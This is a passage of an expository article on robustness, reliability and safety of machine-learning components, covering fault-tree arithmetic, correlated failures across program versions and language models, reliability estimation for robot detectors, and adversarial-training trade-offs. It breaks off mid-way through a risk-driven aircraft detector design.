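# Model robustness and the safety of machine-learning systems

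## What robustness, reliability and safety mean

Model robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model's output stays correct under a specified disturbance, shift or manipulation of its input. In engineering, safety is a property of a whole system, which is safe when its risk of causing harm in the surroundings where it works is acceptably low. The two subjects are connected because learned models now work inside cars, aircraft, medical devices and factory robots, where a wrong output can hurt someone, and because robustness is one of the few qualities of a model that researchers can define mathematically and measure. How much a gain in robustness improves safety depends on what comes between the model's output and the person who might get hurt.

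A robot that delivers groceries along the pavement is one example. Its camera takes images, a detector marks the pedestrians in each image, and a controller sets the speed and applies the brake. The detector is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data. People drew boxes around the pedestrians in many street scenes, and an algorithm adjusted the detector's parameters until its own boxes mostly matched theirs. Nobody wrote down what a pedestrian looks like. The training examples are the only specification such a component has, as the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out, and no collection of examples covers every street.

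A hazard is a state of the system in which harm can follow if circumstances are unfavourable. Kästner's textbook chapter *Safety*, written for software engineers, uses the same kind of robot and describes its hazard as "going too fast while not recognizing pedestrians". The robot can travel the length of a street in that state without hurting anyone if no one else is there. A faulty detector is only one possible cause. The robot may also be going at a speed that suits dry paving when the paving is wet, the speed controller may have a bug, or the brakes may not grip.

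Reliability is the probability that a component does what its users require of it over a stated range of use. For the detector, that could be the share of pedestrians it marks, averaged over the inputs it will meet in service. Engineers call the distribution of those inputs the operational profile. The stated range matters as much as the probability. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. She does not count this as a failure of the brakes, because they worked as designed in a situation they were not designed to handle.

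Leveson's book defines safety as the absence of accidents. The National Academies prefer a graded definition, in which risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, and a system is safe when its risk is below what society tolerates for that use. An airliner and the same aircraft in military service have different limits. The graded definition suits the robot better, since nobody can promise that it will never touch anyone. Under this definition, two robots with identical detectors can differ in safety if one is lighter, slower or padded.

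### Robust against what?

The simplest formal notion is local robustness. Take a model f, an input x, a function d that measures how far apart two inputs are, and a small distance ε. The model is locally robust at x if

for every x′ with d(x, x′) < ε: f(x′) = f(x).

Every input within distance ε of x receives the same output as x. If a detector marks the pedestrian in an image x, it will still mark the pedestrian after any change to the image smaller than ε.

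This formula requires a stable answer but not a correct one. A detector that answers "no pedestrian" to every image satisfies it everywhere, for any ε, so robustness in the fuller sense also requires the right answer at x. A useful model cannot satisfy the formula at every input, because an input close enough to the boundary between two answers has neighbours on the other side. Kästner therefore ties robustness to a given input and its neighbourhood. Researchers do average it over many inputs, but he finds it hard to say what such an average supports in an argument about safety.

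Most of the difficulty is in choosing the distance d. Suppose an image has a million pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and d is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes at each pixel. Dimming the whole picture by 0.05, which a person would hardly notice, moves it a distance of 50. Painting out a child in the background, with a change of 0.5 at each of 200 pixels, moves it only about 7. An ε large enough to include the dimmed picture therefore also includes the picture without the child, and a model that satisfied the formula at that ε would have to give the same answer whether or not the child was there.

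A claim of robustness is incomplete until it names the disturbance. Kästner advises listing the expected changes, such as blur from rain on the lens, low contrast at dusk or a tilted sensor, and defining a distance for each. Some methods can prove robustness for a single input, but he estimates that they need several thousand runs of the model. That is a lot of computation for a robot meant to check its own predictions while driving and switch to a fallback (whatever it does when it does not rely on the model's output). The National Academies add that existing proofs cover narrow classes of change and do not scale to large networks. For a robot outdoors, a more important point in their research agenda is that simple changes to the pixels often cannot describe a change in the weather.

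The source of a disturbance also matters. Random disturbances, such as sensor noise, a raindrop or motion blur as the wheels cross a kerb, arise independently of the model. They occur with some frequency and are temporary. If one blurred image in a thousand causes the detector to fail and the camera takes another image a moment later, the robot loses a fraction of a second.

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training inputs and the inputs it receives in use, and it tends to persist. The National Academies trace it to gaps in the training data, training in simulation, and rare cases that become common. A robot trained in a university town in summer and then moved to a retirement town in January will encounter walking frames, umbrellas and long coats on every street, so its images will stay difficult. Training makes this worse because it tends to lower the average error by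 allowing more mistakes on rare cases. Accidental patterns in the training data also cause errors. Developers found that one system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background.

In a deliberate attack, someone searches for an input that makes the model fail. An input altered on purpose to cause an error is called an adversarial example. Kästner reproduces a well-known case in which a few small stickers on a stop sign led a model to classify it as a speed-limit sign. Average accuracy is a poor measure of protection against such attacks. A detector that withstands 999 out of 1,000 printed jackets protects well against unlucky clothing, but an attacker can try all 1,000 and wear the one that defeats it. Progress against these attacks has been slow. The National Academies found that, as of the end of 2024, researchers had not raised accuracy under attack much above 70 per cent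 on RobustBench, a standard benchmark for image classifiers. Benchmark scores also don't measure whether anyone would bother to attack a grocery robot, since that depends on people rather than on the model.

### How reliability and safety come apart

The usual illustration of the difference between reliability and safety is a pressure tank. In Leveson's version, an engineer strengthens the tank relative to its working pressure. The tank bursts less often, so it is more reliable, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the damage greater. Kästner retells the example with flammable gas and adds a relief valve, which lets gas out when the pressure gets too high. The walls can then be thinner and less reliable, because the tank no longer reaches a pressure at which a rupture does serious harm.

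For the robot, a better detector is like the thicker wall, and a low speed limit near people is roughly like the valve. The comparison is slightly imperfect because a stronger tank bursts more violently, while a better detector makes collisions more violent only if the operator responds by letting the robot go faster, which is a tempting commercial decision. Kästner's own complaint is milder. A better detector makes mistakes rarer, but the one that eventually happens still does its full harm, and a team that spent its effort on the detector may have missed a cheap mechanism that would have limited that harm.

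A system can also cause harm when nothing in it has failed. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and cooling water to its condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred, the computer should leave all controls as they were and sound an alarm. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls while the water flow was still low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

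Every component, including the relief valve, had met its specification, so more reliable components would not have prevented the accident. Leveson writes that the remedy was to open the water valve before the catalyst valve. Similarly, a pavement robot's detector could correctly identify a pedestrian and its controller could correctly stop the robot, but the robot could still block a dropped kerb and leave a wheelchair user stuck in the road behind it.

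Leveson's book also covers the opposite case, in which operators who prevent an accident by breaking a procedure are unreliable but safe. She writes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

### The arithmetic of two detectors

Reliability still matters for safety, and a fault tree shows how much it matters in a particular design. The tree has an unwanted event at the top, linked through gates to its causes below. At an AND gate, all the causes must occur together, and their probabilities multiply if they are independent. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough, and their probabilities roughly add if they are small.

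Suppose the top event is that the robot fails to stop for an obstacle in its path. The robot has two detectors and brakes if either one reports an obstacle. Each detector misses 1 obstacle in 100, a figure invented for this example. The robot drives on only if both detectors miss, which is an AND gate. If the misses are independent, the probability is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. Adding the second detector therefore reduces the risk as much as a hundredfold improvement in the first would. Using several components for the same job in this way is called redundancy. It also increases false alarms, because the robot now stops when either detector reports an obstacle that isn't there.

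The probability that both detectors miss rises if 10 per cent of each one's misses come from a shared cause, such as mud on a window that both cameras look through. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The shared cause contributes 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The remaining misses are still independent, so they contribute 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, or 1.1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the shared cause. That is about eleven times the figure under independence.

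If each detector's miss rate falls to a tenth of what it was, and the shared weakness still causes 10 per cent of its misses, both detectors miss in 0.0001 + 0.0009² of cases, or about 1 in 10,000. This is about the same as the joint miss rate of the original detectors if their misses were independent.

The tree needs one more branch, for brake failure. Suppose that the brake does not hold in 5 encounters out of 10,000, whatever the detectors report. This cause enters through an OR gate, so its probability is added to that of the other causes. The robot then fails to stop for 15.8 obstacles in 10,000 with the original detectors and for 6 with the improved ones. A tenfold improvement in both learned components thus cuts the probability of the top event by a factor of 2.6. A further tenfold improvement would bring it to 5.1 in 10,000, and perfect detectors would leave it at 5.

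| Each detector misses | Portion of misses with a shared cause | Both miss, per 10,000 | Robot fails to stop, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | none | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 10.8 | 15.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| never | – | 0 | 5.0 |

Cutting the shared portion of mistakes from 10 to 1 per cent, without improving either detector, helps nearly as much as making both detectors ten times better. The 30 per cent row shows the opposite risk: if improvements first remove the mistakes unique to each detector and leave the shared ones, part of the expected gain is lost.

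### Do failures coincide?

The size of the shared portion in practice is an empirical question, and software engineers faced it long before machine learning became common. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program from the same specification, all the versions run, and a voter takes the majority output. Engineers hoped that using separate programmers would make the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, for which programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of one program. The embedded-systems writer Jack Ganssle reports that each version went through a million automated tests and that a surprising number failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected a statistical model based on independence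 at the 99 per cent confidence level. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) describe the versions as individually extremely reliable, but report that joint failures were substantially more frequent than expected.

The experiment covered only one programming problem, as Knight and Leveson acknowledged. Supporters of the method objected loudly, and the two replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The result leaves open that several versions are more reliable than one, as they are in the fault tree even with a shared cause. But it does mean that nobody can multiply the versions' failure rates just because different people wrote them. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that experiments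 cannot justify the independence assumption at all at the extreme reliabilities life-critical systems need. Joint failures would be so rare that a test would have to run impossibly long to count them.

Failures can coincide without a shared bug, because some inputs are hard for every system. Suppose 2 per cent of the robot's encounters happen at dusk with people in dark clothes, and each of its two detectors misses 40 per cent of those and 0.2 per cent of the others. Each detector still misses about 1 in 100 overall. If the two fail independently within each group, both miss in about 0.02 × 0.4² of all encounters, or 3.2 in 1,000. That is 32 times the rate an engineer would get by multiplying the overall miss rates, which don't show that both detectors miss far more often in the same conditions.

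Language models can write code cheaply, which has revived interest in producing many versions of a program, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). People also commonly ask several models the same question and take the majority answer. However, the evidence suggests that these models don't fail independently. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. The majority vote was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

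The robot brakes if either detector reports something, so the closer parallel in that benchmark is how often all fifteen models were wrong together. This happened on 1.6 per cent of the questions. Fifteen independent models that each failed half the time would all fail on about 1 question in 33,000.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured how much the errors of different models overlap in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, had a mean correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data did not change the result. In the fault tree, the 10 per cent shared portion corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1 between the two detectors' misses. At 0.77, the second detector would catch fewer than a quarter of the obstacles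 that the first one missed. This conversion is only a rough guide, because it treats forecast errors, which vary in size, like misses, which are all-or-nothing.

Better models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and found more agreement among more accurate models. Some of the agreement has an obvious source, such as related foundations, but one pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Agreeing on the wrong answer is narrower than failing on the same questions, but the finding is a reason to take the 30 per cent row of the table seriously.

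These are all language models answering questions, and the errors of camera detectors may overlap less. But two detectors trained on the same public images, with the same pedestrians missing, could easily make the same errors. Engineers address this by making the redundant parts differ in kind. Leveson explains that nuclear engineers could treat their barriers as independent because the barriers worked on different physical principles, and that replacing physical devices with software undermined this. For the robot, this approach would mean replacing the second camera with a lidar, which measures distance with laser light and copes with dusk.

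In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) rank redundancy among the least effective and most costly ways to design for safety, and prefer to eliminate hazards outright. They cite the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

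### Central problem or building block

Robustness has long been a major concern in research on machine-learning safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) lists robustness to distribution shift as one of five research problems. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) has robustness as one of its four headings, which covers both rare extreme events and deliberate attacks. Both papers treat robustness as one part of safety. The other headings in the 2021 paper are monitoring, alignment (getting models to pursue the goals people intend) and systemic safety, which concerns the settings where people deploy models.

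A good argument for this emphasis is that the safeguards around a model are often learned too, so adding them does not remove the robustness problem. For example, a car that should drive itself only in good weather needs a way to recognise good weather. The National Academies warn that a camera with a learned classifier will make errors at this task, and that detectors of unfamiliar objects are never perfect either.

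Safety engineers start with hazards and ask what happens when the model is wrong, as it eventually will be. Kästner recommends treating every learned model as an unreliable component, and suggests deliberately feeding wrong predictions into a running system to make sure its developers handle them. He accepts robustness as a building block, for example in deciding when to switch to a backup, but objects to focusing on it to the exclusion of everything else. He has seen immense interest in robustness as a safety strategy, often without a broader look at hazards, and insists that it is "fundamentally about reliability, not safety".

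The two positions are closer than they sound, because much of their disagreement depends on whether the system can reach a safe state without the model. The robot can stop, so its designers can accept a mediocre detector if something dependable triggers the stop. Leveson points out that a nuclear plant can rely on shutdown while an aircraft in flight often cannot. Without a simple fallback, safety depends more on the learned component, and the researchers who want it to be robust have the stronger case.

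In 2025, a National Academies committee compared the best image classifier it cited, which labelled 97.0 per cent of a standard test set correctly, with the error rate of 10⁻⁹ commonly expected of safety-critical systems. It concluded that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap. The committee therefore wants engineers to design systems that reach the target even though their learned parts do not, for example by adding fault detection, or radar and lidar that still work when a camera-based recogniser fails. The comparison is loose, because classifier error is measured in wrong labels per image, while safety standards usually use dangerous failures per hour, and a single wrong label is seldom a dangerous failure, but the gap is so large that a change of units would hardly close it.

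The National Academies report lists robustness as one of four qualities of machine-learning components that research should improve, along with quantified uncertainty, the ability to trace errors to their causes, and the ability to detect inputs outside a model's competence. The committee studied physical systems such as vehicles, medical robots and power grids, and did not cover chatbots. Its main finding is that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and barely talk to each other. This divide affects what they measure. Machine-learning researchers have concentrated on how well a model performs under expected conditions and have recently begun to study robustness. The committee found very few established methods for evaluating a whole system, including its learned components, in its real surroundings.

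## From measured robustness to a probability of failure in two robots

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to evaluate a whole system together with its learned parts. They measure how a classifier behaves in small neighbourhoods of its inputs, turn those measurements into a probability of failure, and use that probability in an argument that a whole robot is acceptably safe. They tried it on an underwater vehicle simulated in a model of a laboratory wave tank, and on a physical ground robot that recognises traffic signs.

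The underwater robot inspects equipment such as oil pipelines and wind-farm power cables. It has to follow a route, recognise the objects on its inspection list, keep a minimum distance from them and dock in a cage at the end. Its learned component is YOLOv3, a network that draws boxes around objects in an image and labels them. The simulated tank contains six objects, including a pipe, a gas tank and the docking cage.

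### From a wrong label to a lost safe distance

The analysis begins with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a technique from the chemical industry. A group of experts applies a list of guide words, such as "too late", "no value" and "wrong value", to each flow in a design. For each deviation, they work out what could cause it, what harm could follow and what would prevent it. When they applied "wrong value" to the data that pass from the robot's detector to its path planner, they identified misclassification as a cause, and erratic navigation, unsafe distance, collision and a failed inspection as consequences. They listed three remedies: acoustic guidance, keeping the largest safe distance when the classifier is uncertain, and a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects, which is the only one that calls for a better model. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis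 for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) developed a fuller version for underwater vehicles, with new guide words and three levels of analysis that include the behaviour inside the learned component.

A HAZOP table does not convert directly into a fault tree, because one deviation can have several causes and consequences. Dong and colleagues therefore write out single chains of events. One chain leads from the misclassification of an asset, through three intermediate events, to the loss of a safe distance. It follows the data through the robot. The detector sends its labels to the planner, which calculates the next way-point, and a controller drives the thrusters towards it. If the detector labelled the gas tank as a floating ball, for example, the planner could choose a way-point too close to the tank.

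Each chain becomes one path in a fault tree, with the wrong label at the bottom and the lost distance at the top. Engineers can calculate upwards, as in the pavement robot's tree, or start from a tolerable probability at the top and divide it among the causes to set a target for the classifier.

### How reliable the classifier has to be

An invented example shows how much that target depends on the rest of the robot. Suppose the operator accepts losing the safe distance in 10 of 10,000 approaches to an asset, and currents, thruster faults and other causes account for 4 of those. That leaves 6 for misclassification, so with no sonar the classifier may mislabel at most 6 assets in 10,000. If a sonar independently corrects 9 in 10 wrong labels, the limit rises to 60 in 10,000. If it corrects 99 in 100, the limit is 600 in 10,000, which a fairly mediocre classifier could meet.

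A target of 6 in 1,000 is also loose enough to test directly. About 500 independent and representative approaches without an error would support it with 95 per cent confidence. A target of 6 in a million would take about 500,000, which is why road testing is so slow.

The tolerable probability at the top of the tree has to come from outside it. UK practice requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, given the cost of reducing it further. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and the US Food and Drug Administration has a similar rule for medical devices. Another principle compares risk with the natural death rate of the group least likely to die. Dong and colleagues think that comparison with human performance is the most promising approach for many learned systems. The underwater robot would be compared with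 the divers and remote operators who do inspections now.

The researchers lacked the accident statistics for divers and operators needed to make this comparison, so their safety argument gives no numerical value for the required bound on the classifier's failure probability. Without that value, the study can show that one classifier is more reliable than another, but not that either is reliable enough for the job. The researchers urge manufacturers and operators to start collecting these statistics.

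Railway research has taken this step further. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) reports risk figures for driverless freight trains and concludes that cameras alone can be safe enough if the train combines at least three independent detection modules. Faults in sensors and voting hardware hardly affected the result. A module's failure probability was essentially the product of its classification error probabilities. Multiplying them is correct only if the errors are independent, and the experiments with program versions and language models give reason to doubt that they are.

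### Estimating the probability of a wrong answer

To compare with a target, engineers need the classifier's actual failure probability in use. Dong and colleagues call it the probability of misclassification per random input and write it as

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx.

Here I(x) is 1 if the model misclassifies the input x and 0 otherwise. Op(x) is the operational profile, a probability density over all possible inputs. The integral adds up the density over the inputs the model gets wrong, so λ is the long-run share of wrong answers in use. For the robot, one input is the image frame in which an object first comes into view. Consecutive frames of the same object look almost identical, so counting only the first makes it more plausible that inputs are independent. In a safety argument, I(x) should count only the mistakes that matter for safety.

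Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a camera, because an image of 256 by 256 pixels in three colours is a point in a space of nearly 200,000 dimensions. The method divides the space into small cells instead. For each cell i, the team estimates the share of wrong outputs, λᵢ, and the probability that an input falls in the cell, Opᵢ. It then multiplies and adds:

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ.

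*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents the first version of the method and explains how to choose the size of a cell. In commonly used image collections, the distance between pictures of different classes is greater than the size of the disturbances in most robustness tests. A cell smaller than that distance should contain pictures of only one class, so one labelled image gives the right answer for the whole cell. The researchers then draw random points in the cell, run the model on them and count the mistakes.

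A real partition has an enormous number of tiny cells, but three large ones are enough to show the effect of the weights. The figures are invented.

| Viewing conditions | Share of use | Wrong outputs in the cell | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear water | 90% | 1% | 0.900% |
| Murky water | 9.9% | 5% | 0.495% |
| Strong glare | 0.1% | 50% | 0.050% |
| All | 100% | – | 1.445% |

If the developers removed every mistake in glare, λ would fall from 1.445 to 1.395 per cent. Halving the mistakes in clear water, where the model was already good, would lower it to 0.995 per cent. Fixing glare would cut the unweighted average over the three cells from 18.7 to 2 per cent, a ninefold improvement, even though the robot would make almost as many mistakes as before.

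Software engineers have known about this effect for decades. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, describes a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of those faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

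A rare cell can still matter a great deal for safety, because λ weights mistakes by frequency, regardless of their consequences. If glare occurs mostly when the robot is working close to a gas pipe, its 0.05 per cent may include most of the dangerous errors. An engineer would then give that kind of error its own branch in the fault tree, with its own target.

Calculating the share of wrong outputs in each cell also requires the true label, which a plain measurement of robustness doesn't use. A classifier that answers "dog" to every image is perfectly robust, but it is wrong whenever the image shows something else. Dong and colleagues therefore measure how often the outputs in a cell match the true label, a property researchers call astuteness. Robustness figures can support a reliability claim only if they take the true label into account.

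### What adversarial training did to the estimates

Adversarial training changes the examples a model learns from. For each training image x with label y, an algorithm searches for the alteration δ, no larger than ε, that increases the model's error the most. It then adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the error on the altered image:

minimise over θ the average of max loss(f_θ(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

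Dong and colleagues compared normal training with adversarial training, in which altered images replaced all the originals. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, adversarial training raised test error from 8.5 to 16.3 per cent but lowered the estimated λ from 31.5 to 9.7 per cent. Test error covers only undisturbed images, while the estimate also covers disturbed versions of each image, on which the normally trained model did much worse.

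The 9.7 per cent figure needs some caution, because noise should not make a model more accurate than it is on clean images. The estimate is probably this low because it includes training images, on which the adversarially trained model was wrong only 0.13 per cent of the time. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the team assessed 70,000 regions, the same number as there are images in the full collection, including 60,000 training images. There the estimated λ of the normally trained model was 0.05 per cent, although that model got 2.4 per cent of the test images wrong. A stricter estimate would probably not change the ranking of the two CIFAR-10 models, since even 16.3 per cent is far below 31.5, but the values are too uncertain to use in a fault tree.

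In the underwater simulation, adversarial training again improved the estimate, with a modest loss of accuracy. The loss was larger for the ground robot, which had to recognise five kinds of traffic sign. Its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed objects and false detections, fell from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that a loss this large may cancel the benefit and make the detector less reliable overall.

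The loss also varied widely between signs. Average precision fell from 0.99 to 0.52 for the one-way sign but hardly changed for the cross sign. This training would therefore harm a robot that works among one-way streets much more than one that encounters mostly cross signs, so the operational profile should influence the choice of training method.

### The assumptions behind the estimate

Dong and colleagues' simplest test case shows how much the estimate depends on its assumptions. The data are points on a square, which the team divided into 62,500 cells. The estimated λ was 0.4891 per cent, with an upper confidence bound of 0.4899 per cent. The model's test error was 1.8 per cent, nearly four times as high. If the test points represent actual use, such a narrow confidence interval should be closer to the test error.

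Unknown true labels may explain part of the gap. Most cells in a large input space contain no labelled example, so the method uses the majority vote of the model's own predictions inside the cell as the true label. If the model is wrong throughout a cell, the method counts the cell as correct. The team acknowledges that relying on the vote is a strong assumption if the model does very badly in some regions, and suggests paying people to label those regions, though finding them is harder than labelling them.

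The calculation also treats the estimates for different cells as independent, mainly to keep the mathematics manageable, and the team finds this assumption hard to justify in practice. A detector that has learned to rely on a particular background will fail in many neighbouring cells together. Errors in the estimates then add up instead of cancelling out, so the true uncertainty is larger than the calculated one.

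The method also assumes that inputs are spread evenly within each cell. That may suit random sensor noise, but fading daylight changes all the pixels in the same direction, so the resulting images occupy only a small part of a cell.

The operational profile comes from the collected images, on the assumption that they are a random sample of future use. But developers usually collect balanced training data, with enough examples of every class. In the three-cell example, a stormy season that raised the share of murky water from 9.9 to 50 per cent would raise λ from 1.4 to about 3 per cent, with the model unchanged. Engineers can reduce this problem by reweighting the data or by updating the profile while the robot is working. Neither requires labelling images, so this is one of the easier weaknesses to repair.

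The estimate is even rougher for real images, because there are far too many cells to examine. For the underwater robot, the team compressed each image to eight numbers, estimated the profile in that smaller space and sampled a limited number of regions. They also checked the method against direct sampling on a medical model, a decision tree with 11 inputs that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients. The cell method gave about the same answer as 100,000 random samples. That is encouraging, but a camera image has far more than 11 inputs.

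Finally, the estimate covers only the label. The safety argument also depends on the detector locating an object accurately, reporting it in time and keeping track of it, and Dong and colleagues leave those claims for future work. The HAZOP entry "too late" therefore has no probability, even though a correct label is useless if it arrives after the robot has come too close.

### Later reliability arguments

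In *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* (2025), Hu, Di Sandro and colleagues extend AMLAS, an established process for building safety arguments about learned components. They found that AMLAS did not adequately cover changes in the operating environment, such as frost or dimmer light, and their extension requires developers to argue that performance stays "reasonably unaffected" by such changes. They call this reliability, but it is closer to robustness, because it concerns whether a change hurts performance rather than how often the change occurs. A safety argument should cover both the effect of a change and its frequency, since a detector that fails completely in frost may be acceptable in Singapore, where there is no frost.

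The operational profile is now also used to assess language models. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the reliability that matters to a vendor, to a programmer and to someone who writes only Python. Zhao cites its finding that GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one reading test and 55.2 per cent on another. A user with four easier tasks for every harder one could expect a score of about 84 per cent, and a user with the opposite mix about 62 per cent.

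Zhao wants a reliability claim to specify the users, the version of the system, the unit of use, what counts as a failure and the statistical confidence. He also warns against counting robustness twice. Dong and colleagues had summarised their approach as reliability equals generalisability times robustness, where generalisability means performance on new data. If the test images already contain the blur and noise of actual use, the error rate measured on them includes failures caused by blur and noise, and multiplying by a robustness score would count those failures again.

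### When robustness is worth the lost accuracy

The loss of accuracy in both of Dong's robots is typical of adversarial training. Researchers have tried for years to reduce the trade-off between accuracy and robustness with different training objectives and additional unlabelled data, but *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes it as hard to handle. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 model with 82.1 per cent accuracy on clean images and 50.7 per cent under a strong attack. Training against larger alterations reduced clean accuracy by 4.5 points, to 77.6 per cent, and raised accuracy under attack by only 0.2 points.

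One explanation is that accurate models combine many weakly predictive features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as an informal theorem. Suppose, for example, that each of 10,000 independent features has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the right answer and a standard deviation of 1. A single feature predicts the answer barely better than chance. The average of all of them has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.9 per cent of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 towards the wrong answer changes the mean to −0.03, which makes the classifier wrong about 99.9 per cent of the time. A classifier that has to withstand this attack must ignore the weak features and rely on a stronger one, which might be right only 95 per cent of the time.

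The theorem shows that such data can exist, but not how much of the accuracy lost on photographs has this cause. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) cites the researcher Nakkiran's different view that accuracy falls because the models are too simple to be both accurate and robust. If so, larger or better models could recover some of the lost accuracy.

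Random shifts of the same size would hardly affect the classifier in the calculation, because they cancel out in the average. Resistance to random noise is therefore the more relevant measure for a robot that nobody is attacking. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models on resistance to both noise and attack, and concluded that adversarial training, which targets deliberate attacks, usually improves resistance to noise as well. However, its noise score covers only images that a model already classified correctly without noise, so it leaves out the accuracy that models lose through adversarial training.

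Multiplying clean accuracy by the noise score accounts for that loss of clean accuracy. Each product is approximately the share of all CIFAR-10 test images that a model gets right under added noise, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Clean images | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.08 | Noise up to 0.1 | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 0% |
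| With random noise | 94.2% | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 49.5% |

Compared with standard training, adversarial training lowers accuracy by nine points with noise up to 0.03 but raises it by more than twenty with noise up to 0.1. Training on random noise lowers clean accuracy by less than one point and gives the best results with noise up to 0.08, though it offers practically no protection against an attack. Some other methods are designed as a compromise. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes one that kept clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 within a point of standard training, but Zhang and colleagues measured a loss of about five points for essentially the same approach.

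Dong and colleagues used a radius of 0.1 for CIFAR-10 because the distance between classes allowed cells of that size. They did not measure how much noise a camera produces. Their finding that adversarial training improves reliability therefore applies to fairly heavy disturbance. Based on the table, a robot with a clean camera image and no attacker would make fewer mistakes with either of the other two models.

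## Training an aircraft detector against the errors that cause collisions

Dong and colleagues estimated a failure probability that counts every wrong label equally, whether harmless or dangerous. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) instead calculated how much a given mistake adds to the risk of a collision, then used that figure to train an aircraft detector.

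The system is for an autonomous aircraft, which has no pilot to look out for traffic. A camera photographs the sky ahead, and a detector, a later version of the YOLO network used in the underwater robot, marks any other aircraft in the image. When the detector finds one, the system contacts it electronically to get its position and speed. A controller then orders a climb, a descent or no change. This is closed-loop operation, in which the model's outputs change the world and so change its next inputs. The risk calculation covers only missed aircraft because it assumes that a false alarm causes an unnecessary manoeuvre but does not make a collision more likely.

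### The risk of one missed aircraft

The state s describes an encounter: the height difference between the two aircraft, how fast it is changing, the controller's last command and the time left until they are horizontally close. The error ε is 0 if the detector reports the other aircraft and 1 if it misses it. The risk of making that error in that state is

ρ_α(s, ε) = CVaR_α[Z(s, ε)].

Z(s, ε) is the cost when the encounter ends, given the current error ε. It is random because the detector may also miss the aircraft in later images. The cost is 150 minus the height difference in metres when the two aircraft pass, so it is highest if they pass at the same height. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is an average over the worst outcomes. With α = 0 it is the ordinary mean, with α = 0.9 it is the mean of the worst tenth, and as α approaches 1 only the worst outcome counts.

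The researchers calculate backwards from the end of the encounter, where the cost of every height difference is known. For one second earlier, they work out where each command would take the aircraft and what that would cost, then repeat this for each preceding second. They also assume how often the detector will miss in the remaining seconds, based on running a conventionally trained detector on 10,000 images. A higher α makes the result more pessimistic, in case that assumption is wrong.

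How much a miss matters is the difference between two risks:

w_α(s) = ρ_α(s, 1) − ρ_α(s, 0).

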